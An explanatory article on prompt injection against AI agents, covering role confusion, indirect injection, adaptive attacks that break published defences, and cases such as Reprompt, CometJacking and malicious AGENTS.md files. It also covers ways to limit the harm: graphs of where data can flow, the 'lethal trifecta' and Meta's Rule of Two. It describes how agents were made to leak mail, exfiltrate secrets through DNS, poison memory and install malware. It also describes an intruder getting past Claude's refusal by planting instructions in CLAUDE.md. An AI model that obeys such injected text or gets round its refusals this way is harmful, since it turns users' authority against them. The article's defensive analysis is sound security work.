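# What a Prompt-Injected AI Model Can Reach: Data, Tools, Outbound Channels and Memory

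## What is prompt injection, and why ask what the model can reach?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model depart from what its user or operator asked for. A model is "influenced" if an injection has steered its next outputs or actions.

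The harm a prompt injection can do depends mostly on what data the model can read, what actions it can trigger, where it can send information and what text it carries into later sessions. A translation service that can only return text to the person using it will, at worst, return a bad translation. Much the same injected text could lead an assistant that can open a mailbox and send messages to send a contract to a stranger.

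### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each encoded as a number) and repeatedly predicts the next one until it has produced a reply. Its context window holds everything it sees at each step, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation and any web page it has just fetched. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this input as a single continuous stream.

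Developers try to separate the parts of the input by wrapping each one in tags that give it a role, which is meant to determine how much weight the model gives the text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the roles in OpenAI's interface from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Text from an outside source gets its own role, and the model should use it as information and never follow instructions in it. But the tags are tokens too. The model learned to follow them in training, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

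Ye and colleagues tested how well the habit holds in several models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier assigned passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags and 83% with the tags removed. The figure was again 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text, which shows that the style of the text had more influence than the label.

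The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also reworded one family of attack texts to remove the telltale style while keeping the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Much of these attacks' success seems to depend on their style.

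### Agents, tools and the loop

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. A tool is a function the model can ask for, such as reading a file, sending an email or running code. Some tools come with the agent. Others come from outside suppliers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Bolin sets out the loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and other agents follow the same outline:

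1. The program assembles the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the working environment and the user's request.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a piece of structured text that names a tool and says what to do with it.
3. If the model produced a tool call, the program carries it out and appends the result to the context.
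4. The program queries the model again with the longer context, and the loop returns to step 2 until the model writes a reply with no tool call in it.

One request can trigger hundreds of rounds of tool calls. When the user sends another message, the model receives it along with the history, including earlier tool results, so a paragraph that entered in the third round may still be in the model's input in the thirtieth.

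An attacker gets in at step 3, because the program appends whatever the tool returned, no matter who wrote it. A defender also has the most control at step 3, because the model only writes a request, and ordinary software decides whether to carry it out. That software can block the call, limit it or ask the user to approve it first. These protections may not cover every tool. Codex, for example, runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, which restricts file and network access, but the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

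### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted an experiment in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to drop the task and write a taunt, and GPT-3 wrote the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to his instructions that the passage might contain tricks. A day after the first post, the software developer Simon Willison named the exploit "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He pointed out that companies were already building products by adding their customers' text to their own prompts.

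The translation trick is a direct injection, meaning that the injected text arrives in the user's own turn, usually because the attacker is typing it. Within days, people did the same to a recruitment startup's Twitter bot and got it to threaten the president. The bot's job was to post replies, so the startup suffered little more than embarrassment.

An indirect injection is an instruction placed in content that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant's CV contains text, invisible to a human reader, that instructs the model to approve the candidate. The instruction reaches the model through the CV, even though the recruiter typed nothing unusual and the applicant never used the system.

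Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect injection and built the first demonstrations. They ran some on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and others on a mock assistant with web search, email, an address book and a simple memory. In one Bing Chat session, an injection told the model to find out the user's name without raising suspicion, but not how to do it. When the researcher playing the user mentioned that he was a journalist, the chatbot asked about his work, got a name and offered him a link with the name encoded in it. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. In the mock email program, the model forwarded the injection to people in the address book. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but the mock tools returned prepared content, and the results do not establish how often the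 attacks would succeed.

Sources define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for text from a third party, which excludes users who attack the system they are typing into. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user tries to get a model to break its designer's rules, typically to produce harmful content. A direct injection can also be a jailbreak.

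### The confused deputy

The pattern behind indirect injection is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission. The debugging output replaced the company's billing records.

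Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, with no way to specify which applied to a given write, even though no single line of its code was wrong. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable pass that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a pass for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no pass for it.

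An agent fits the description closely. It has its user's authority over a mailbox, a code repository or a bank account, and it reads text from people who have no such authority. When the agent requests a tool call, the surrounding program approves it because the agent is allowed to use the tool, and the call carries no record of whose text prompted it.

In *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, a technical director at the security vendor Check Point describes a company that used agents to check its security logs for signs of attack. Web request headers can hold free text, and intruders used one to tell the agent to stop logging traffic from their address for ten minutes, which it did. The company is unnamed and Check Point sells protection against such attacks, so the story is more an illustration than a documented incident.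 It does show that an attacker needs little direct access when the agent already controls the log.

### From blocking injections to limiting them

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a long-standing attack on websites in which someone types part of a database command into a form and the site pastes it into a command of its own. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison at first hoped for a similar solution for language models. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he had no reliable answer, and by April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from user text was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

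In a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection can't be fixed the way injection attacks on databases can. A database treats instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training it to prefer instructions, or marking which parts are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler because they knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the user's output, but a model has no such lines to repair. He advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of attacks, with more weight on fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do. Where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining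 risk, he suggests it consider not using a language model.

This is an argument from how models are built, and David C hedges it: there is "a good chance" that no proper fix will come. A defence might still work well enough in practice without being watertight in principle. Several had claimed to. Two months before his article, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, had put twelve published defences to the test, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. (An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal comes about, as a given test defines it.)

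The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objected that defenders kept testing against fixed lists of old attacks, while real attackers adapt. So they built attacks that repeatedly try a candidate text against the defended system, score the result and revise the text. One version used gradients, which show how small changes to an input alter the output. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third generated new candidates from successful ones. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 human participants.

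| Kind of defence | How it works | Result under automated adaptive attack, as Nasr and colleagues report it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text marks trusted content, repeats the task or warns off harmful requests | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95% success; RPO: 96–98% |
| Training | The model learns from example attacks | StruQ: success in every case tried; MetaSecAlign: 96%; Circuit Breakers: 100% |
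| Filtering | A separate detector flags suspect text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check shows whether the input has steered the model | MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the design; Data Sentinel: over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

By contrast, MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of the standard attacks in a fixed test, AgentDojo, which is a benchmark of agents doing office-like tasks. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario.

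These rates do not rank the defences against one another, because RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks and the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure. A single success among hundreds of competitors also counted as a break. The attackers had ample computing power and, against the filters, saw the detector's confidence score after each try. Someone who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant gets no such feedback, though they may be able to rehearse on a copy of the same product. Nasr and colleagues say they were testing whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break, and they grant that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their study does show that a near-zero score on a fixed test is not a guarantee.

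OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) states that most of the attacks on ChatGPT the company knows of fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. Independent tests by Ye and colleagues also found that ordinary attacks usually fail. When agents summarised a web page containing a standard hidden injection, they leaked a file of secrets in at most 2% of attempts on every model except the small gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. But text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. More training does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated.

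OpenAI's statement also covers only the attacks it knows about, so it may miss successful ones that went unnoticed, and it gives no overall rate. The same document describes a 2025 email attack that worked half the time in testing. The email was written to look like routine office correspondence, and OpenAI thinks the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than simple commands to the model. Detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, so OpenAI does not rely on the model to refuse every attack. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so it caps the refunds. An agent's design should likewise limit the harm when some attacks succeed, which in practice means examining where untrusted text can influence the use of a dangerous capability.

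Meta had reached a similar position the previous October. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025) describes Meta's "Rule of Two", which would let an unsupervised agent do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside.

These points shift the question from whether an attacker can steer the model to what they gain by doing so. David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, which requires no estimate of how often attacks succeed. For the CV screener, the worst outcome is a bad shortlist. For an assistant that can search a company's files and send email in an employee's name, it is much worse. Raising the share of attacks the model refuses from 90% to 99% doesn't change that worst outcome.

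## Does it matter whether the injection is direct or indirect?

Whether an injection is direct or indirect is a poor guide to how much harm it can do, because the distinction only describes how the attacker's text reached the model. A better guide is to compare what the model can do when it follows the text with what the attacker could already do, since the attacker gains any permissions that only the model had.

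A coding agent on a programmer's own laptop runs commands with the same permissions as the signed-in user, as NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* explains. If the programmer types an injection that gets the agent to delete her files, she has done something she could have done herself with one command.

Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot looks up orders through a database account that can read every customer's records. The shop relies on the model to request only the current customer's records. A customer who steers the model could read other people's orders and addresses, and perhaps the developer's hidden instructions. This is also a direct injection, and it is serious because the application can reach things that the customer can't. The Hacker News, a security news site, listed a flaw that created a similar problem inside companies. It involved the programming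 editor Cursor and Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, and could let people without administrator rights change budget controls, though the described attack starts with a malicious link.

In an indirect injection, the attacker often starts with nothing except a place to put some text. The model then acts with the victim's authority, as a confused deputy does, so the attacker usually gains much more access than they had. The gain can also be small. NVIDIA found that a malicious dependency (a package of outside code that a project relies on) could steer OpenAI's Codex through an instruction file, but acknowledges that an attacker whose package is running on the machine already has a form of code execution.

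| Who writes the text | Type | Whose authority the model uses | What the writer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer, to her own coding agent | Direct | Her own | No new access |
| A customer, to a shop's chatbot | Direct | The shop's shared database account | Other customers' records, hidden instructions |
| A stranger, in an email that an assistant reads | Indirect | The mailbox owner's | The owner's mail and anything else the assistant can reach |
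| The maker of a malicious package already running on the victim's machine | Indirect | The victim's | Probably little, since the package can already run code |

The comparison misses one kind of harm. According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish account of research by Check Point, an intruder used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first. The intruder then put instructions for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to check its security) into a file that Claude Code loads at the start of each session, and later sessions followed them. The intruder wrote 1,088 commands, which led the AI to carry out 5,317. The agent did work for the intruder but gave them no access that their own account lacked. This was a jailbreak, and limiting what an agent can reach does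 little good when the attacker sets the limits.

In the other cases, permissions are the right thing to examine. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". They also set out the usual rule, which is to trust the developer's instructions and the user's own input but nothing else the agent reads. The rule works only if the user wrote what appears in the user's turn.

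### Links that fill in the user's prompt

Many AI services accept a prompt in a web link. When the user opens the link, the service runs the text at the end of the address as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that uses this feature against Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The attacker writes instructions into a genuine Microsoft link and persuades the victim to click it. Copilot then runs the instructions in the victim's session, which stays valid after the victim closes the chat.

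Varonis, a data security company, designed its demonstration to extract the user's name and location and a summary of their last conversation. Copilot sent each item out by requesting a web address that contained it, and the researchers' server answered with the next instruction. The first instruction in the attack is direct, but the later ones are indirect because they arrive in web content. With both types, the attacker's gain comes from Copilot using the victim's session.

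Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published its account in January 2026, and the attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product. Later that year, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which targeted the business product's search feature and also began with one click on a Microsoft link. SearchLeak could reach the victim's mailbox, calendar and company files, which was much more of an employer's data than the first attack could reach. IT-Administrator's *Copilot verriet alles per Linkklick* points out that the business version worked with all of the user's permissions for company data in Microsoft 365, so the attacker in effect gained them too. It gives salary data and takeover plans as examples of what the files might contain. SearchLeak needed two further web flaws to get the data out, and Microsoft has fixed it too.

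Gispan (2025), in *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, describes a similar attack, CometJacking, on Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet treated part of a link's address as instructions to the assistant. One setting in the address made the assistant consult what it had stored about the user instead of searching the web. Users can also connect Comet to Gmail and Google Calendar. Gispan's team at the security company LayerX built one link with instructions to copy the user's email to the team's server, and another that took calendar invitations.

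LayerX reported this to Perplexity in August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". But a stranger had written the query, and the user's mail went to the stranger's server. Perplexity's answer would be reasonable if the user had written the query, since people are allowed to read their own mail.

Both attacks exploit the rule that the user's own input is trustworthy. Narisetty and colleagues note a known weakness in this rule. If someone tricks a user into pasting in untrusted text, the text is labeled as trusted from the start, and every later check relies on that label. With a link that fills in the prompt, the attacker doesn't even need the user to paste anything. Varonis recommends that vendors treat prefilled prompts as untrusted input at every stage, which means basing trust on who wrote the text rather than where it was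 entered.

### Files that agents obey by design

Coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where they start. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. A project's developers normally write this file to tell the agent which tools to use or how to run the tests. The file's contents reach the model the same way an indirect injection does, but the agent is supposed to follow them.

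The vendor Prompt Security showed that a stranger who wrote a project's AGENTS.md file could redirect the agent of anyone who opened the project in VS Code, because the editor included the file automatically. In the vendor's demonstration, the agent emailed internal data outside the organisation.

In an October 2026 case, the victim had to do even less. Forever Security, a security company, stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install a malicious package called function-color, and traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file got there, but the researchers assume that a browser downloaded it from a compromised website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Websites can save files to that folder without a click or a permission request. Operating systems ask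 for confirmation before running a downloaded program, but not for an instruction file, because it is plain text.

Forever Security then reproduced the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). When a user opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package. This worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator. The file is long and reads like ordinary engineering guidelines. This seems to help, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

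The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. The file contained instructions to save a settings change that would send the agent's traffic to a server the researchers controlled, which was presented as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code saved the change about half the time. Each request then carried the user's login token, which keeps the user signed in, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. The two rates aren't a fair comparison of the products, because the files contained different instructions.

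A website that can do no more than save a text file ends up running commands as the user, provided the agent starts in the Downloads folder. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that about half of Forever Security's customers start an agent there at least sometimes, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on their machines. Those customers have bought software to monitor their agents, so they may not be typical.

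Forever Security seems to go too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, on the grounds that an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as intended. Codex already limits this by following an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder. But Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and Codex then follows an AGENTS.md file in it regardless of who wrote the file. OpenAI could exclude Downloads, or have Codex ask before it follows a file that has just arrived from the web.

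The security company Backslash found that Codex, in a mode meant for unattended use, runs commands from an AGENTS.md file without asking for approval, so approval prompts offer no protection there. Attackers can also avoid checks on special files by hiding instructions in ordinary ones. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack hidden in a README, the introductory document found in nearly every code project. When someone asks the agent to test the project's security, the agent reads in the README that the project has a script for this and runs it. Claude Code warns about trusting a folder when certain settings files are present, but a README doesn't trigger the warning.

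### The same text in different places

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the location of an injection matters by putting the same text in different places. They built 30 long tasks in three settings: programming, office-style tool use, and daily work in applications such as Slack and GitHub. They used 36 possible locations for the text and 24 attacker goals. They ran eight agents, each built on a different model, and counted only the cases in which the agent had read the injected text.

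The programming tests also included injections outside the files, either at the end of the user's own prompt or in the description that tells the agent what a tool does. This allows a rare like-for-like comparison of direct and indirect delivery. The rates below are for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Location of the text | Lists all the files for later collection | Writes insecure database code | Copies the system's account file |
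|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% |
| To-do file | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% |

Guo and colleagues call this the "trust region effect" because agents behave as if they trust some parts of their surroundings more than others. They inferred this trust from behaviour and did not measure anything inside the models, so the name does not explain the pattern. The pattern also varies by agent. In the office-style tests, OpenAI's older GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries.

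Where an attacker places the injected text can matter a lot. On office tasks held back for testing, moving a standard attack text from a random place to the place with the best past results raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 39% to 77%. An attacker wouldn't need a clever model to choose the place, since GPT-5.4 chose no more reliably than a simple ranking of past results.

The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the fixed text in at most 2.6% of cases in any setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 67% of the programming cases. Low rates against fixed text may not hold against other attacks. In a set of 30 office cases, three standard attack texts never succeeded against GPT-5.4, but text from an attacking model trained only against GPT-4o succeeded in a third of the cases.

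Failed attacks may also leave little trace. When GPT-5.4 read an injection in the office-style tests and did not carry it out, it ignored the text about two-thirds of the time and flagged or refused it the rest of the time. A company that counted refusals in its logs would miss most attempts.

### What predicts the harm

The location of the injected text affects how often an attack works, but the damage from a successful attack depends on the agent's permissions. In the programming tests, those permissions were the same whichever file held the text. If the agent copied the account file, the attacker got the same file whether the instruction came from a README or a spreadsheet.

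The location of an injection also affects who can attack. Anyone can post a hotel review, but a tool's description comes from its supplier, and a stranger can't normally write in the user's turn without something like a prefilled link. The places where injected text is most persuasive are often the hardest to reach. Reprompt and the Downloads file are worrying because each gave an outsider an easy way into a place that the agent treats as authoritative.

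Whether an injection is direct or indirect, and whether it arrives in a link, a README or a data file, determines where a defender has to put a check. For instance, a filter that scans only incoming email and web pages would miss Reprompt's first instruction. The potential harm depends on whose account the agent's tools use and whether the person who wrote the injected text already had that access. The shop in the earlier example could limit the harm by having its chatbot look up orders with the logged-in customer's own permissions. A customer's injection could then succeed just as often, but it would return only that customer's orders.

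## How is a path traced from untrusted text to harm?

An injection does harm only if the attacker's text can reach the model and the model's output can then reach something that matters. An analyst can check this by drawing the system as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are the inputs, the model's context, data stores, tools, memory and outside destinations. An arrow runs from one node to another wherever text or data can flow that way.

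The idea of tracing this path comes from ordinary software security. Researchers have long searched operating systems, web applications and other programs for "taint-style" vulnerabilities, in which untrusted input flows into a sensitive operation (*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, 2026). They can follow the input through an ordinary program's code, but in an agent the input passes through a language model, where nobody can follow it in the same way.

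### Drawing the graph

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe an office assistant whose user asks it to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. An analyst could trace the danger in six steps:

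1. List every place where text enters the context, and who can write there. Anyone who knows the user's address can write to the inbox.
2. List the data that the tools can read, and who may see it. The whole mailbox counts, even though the task needs only a few emails.
3. List what each tool can change and where it can send data. Include the tools built into the agent as well as any that the user added.
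4. Add anything that the agent can write now and read later, such as memory or a shared folder. These create loops back into the context.
5. Draw an arrow into the context from each input and data store, and an arrow out of it to each tool. Then join each tool to whatever it changes and wherever it sends data.
6. Start from each place where an attacker can write, and follow the arrows forward.

Step 5 assumes that any text in the context can influence any tool call. *Twin Agent* (2026) expresses the reason as A = π(T, U, I), where A is the agent's next action and π is the way the model picks it. In an agent without special protection, that choice depends jointly on the trusted text in the context (T), the untrusted text (U) and the record of what the agent has done so far (I).

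This is a cautious assumption, since a model may ignore an injected sentence. But separating information from different sources inside a model is still a research challenge, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and elsewhere. The graph therefore shows which harms are possible, but not how often they would happen.

Leaving out an arrow is a worse mistake than drawing an unnecessary one. In a case from the same paper, Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it ran ping without asking. Ping checks whether another computer is responding, and it first looks up that computer's name in DNS, the internet's address directory. An injection hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and put them into the name, so that the lookup sent them to the attacker's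 server. An analyst who assumed ping was harmless would have drawn no arrow from it to the outside.

### Two conditions for harm

The analyst then looks for two kinds of failure:

- Confidentiality fails if an attacker can write into the context and secret data can flow through it to a place the attacker can read.
- Integrity fails if attacker-written text can flow through the context to a tool that changes something.

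The office assistant fails both tests. The attacker can write to the inbox, and the assistant can read the rest of the mailbox and send email to any address. Even if the mailbox held nothing secret, the attacker could use the assistant to send messages in the user's name.

Secret data can leak without entering the model's context. An agent that can run commands could upload a file it has never opened, so the graph should include any data the model can use a tool to move.

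Whether data counts as secret depends on who might receive it. Costa and colleagues label each piece of data with the people who may read it and the people who could have written it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the summary, so its list of possible writers includes all of them. As the agent reads more, the list of permitted readers can only shrink and the list of possible writers can only grow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this kind of labeling to Denning's work in 1976.

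With these labels, software can check both conditions before each tool call. It allows a consequential call only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and it sends a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the contents. With the confidentiality check alone, an attacker could still use an injection to make the assistant send a message, but only to people already allowed to read its contents.

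Some leaks get past the confidentiality check. Suppose an injection gets the agent to open one web page if the user's salary is above a certain figure and another if it is below. Neither address contains the salary, but the owner of the pages can tell from the agent's choice whether it is above that figure. Each visit reveals very little, but an agent can make many. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't stop such implicit flows. They argue that a rule strict enough to stop them would in effect ban almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret. The graph does include this path, because it has an arrow from the context to the browser.

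### Why the order of events matters

A tool call is exposed only to what the agent has already read. Suppose an assistant opens a payroll file, opens an attacker's email and sends one message, in different orders:

| Order of events | Could the attacker steer the message? | Could the message contain payroll data? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll file, message, attacker's email | No | Yes, but the attacker had no part in it |
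| Attacker's email, message, payroll file | Yes | No |
| Attacker's email, payroll file, message | Yes | Yes |
| Payroll file, attacker's email, message | Yes | Yes |

Opening the payroll file before the attacker's email doesn't protect the data, because the file's contents are still in the context when the agent reads the email. The safer orders are also less safe than they look, because the table covers a single message and an injection could get the agent to send another one later. The order protects the data only if software outside the model removes the agent's ability to send messages, and does so at the right moment.

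A tool call's exposure to injection depends on what the model had read when it chose the call. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read three emails and post them to a colleague on Slack. An ordinary agent reads the emails before it decides to post, so an injection in them could change the recipient. Another design keeps the emails out of the model's context and gives it only a label for them, which it can use to post the emails without reading them. The colleague still receives any injected text, but that text can't change where the emails are sent.

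Starting a new session clears the context but not the memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which an injection in a document or website wrote instructions into the app's memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image with the conversation text in its address. A graph of any of those later conversations would show no untrusted document, so the analyst has to include the memory in the graph and ask who could have written to it.

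### Source-sink analysis and the lethal trifecta

Several published frameworks are simpler versions of this method. One is the source-sink analysis that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. An attacker needs both. This analysis is close to the integrity condition but leaves out everything between the source and the sink.

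*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) catalogues sources and sinks in software for building agents. Its sources include web search tools, and its sinks include tools that run code, send data to web addresses or write files. One of the file-writing tools writes a report, which would do little harm if only the user read it but could do much more if another agent treated it as instructions. To decide whether a tool is a sink, an analyst has to look at what happens to its output.

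A source and a sink are not enough for data theft, because there must also be something to steal. In June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

This is the confidentiality condition as a checklist. Users can apply it without drawing anything, which suits Willison's audience, since he was writing partly for people who combine tools from different suppliers. No supplier controls that combination, though each may have made its own tool carefully.

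One tool can also provide all three capabilities. In Willison's example, GitHub's MCP server let an agent read public issues (comments and bug reports that anyone can file), read the user's private code and create pull requests (proposed changes to code). An attacker could file an issue containing an injection and then read the stolen data in a public pull request.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023, including several from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route out, which removes the graph's arrow to the attacker and leaves the others in place. This suggests that removing one part of the trifecta works against a known theft, though each fix applied to the reported route.

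The trifecta leaves out harm that involves no theft, such as when an agent reads a stranger's email and then deletes a folder without sending anything to anyone.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it advises that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

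- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains an injection to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because Email-Bot has all three properties, and Meta shows how removing any one of them would stop it:

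| Configuration | What changes | Where the attack stops | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| [BC] | Email-Bot processes email only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | The spam never enters the context | A friend could forward the attacker's text, or lose control of their account |
| [AC] | Email-Bot has no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance in a test environment | The injection works but finds nothing of value | The bot can't do its job, which is to manage a real inbox |
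| [AB] | Email-Bot sends new email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The stolen data can't reach the attacker | The person may approve without reading, or a trusted recipient may get something they shouldn't see |

The last column is mostly an assessment of Meta's example from the graph, though Meta does warn about users who confirm blindly. Meta's examples are all hypothetical, and it reports no tests of how well the rule works.

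Reading the web can count as communicating externally, because an agent can put data in the address it requests. Meta's imaginary travel assistant is an [AB] agent that searches the web and holds the user's personal details. It may visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, never one it built itself.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. In its example, the agent starts in [AC], where it can use the internet freely, and then makes a one-way switch to [B], where it can access internal systems but communication is disabled. This protects the internal data because the agent can't send anything out once it has access to that data. Turning communication back on in the same session would remove the protection.

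The switch leaves a gap if the developer disables only communication. Text from the internet is still in the context when the agent enters the internal systems, so an injection could get it to change or delete something there. To give up [C] completely, the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those systems. Giving up [A] halfway through a session doesn't work, because the untrusted pages the agent has already read stay in its context.

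#### The dispute over "safe"

Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap between any two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in his blog series *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to that label. He argued that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He also noted that an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

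Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without [B] may change things and communicate freely, but it may not access any system that matters to the user's security. It might work in a tight sandbox, for example. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk", and one of the authors wrote that the rule is a minimum for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection and is not sufficient for security.

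The reply answers most of Willison's objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a shop's agent reads customer reviews and can delete product pages. It handles no private data, so a developer might decide it has only [A] and [C]. On Ayzenberg's reading, though, the live website is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three. Any tool that can do serious damage gives an agent both [B] and [C]. For such tools, the rule amounts to the integrity condition that an agent that reads untrusted text shouldn't make important changes unsupervised.

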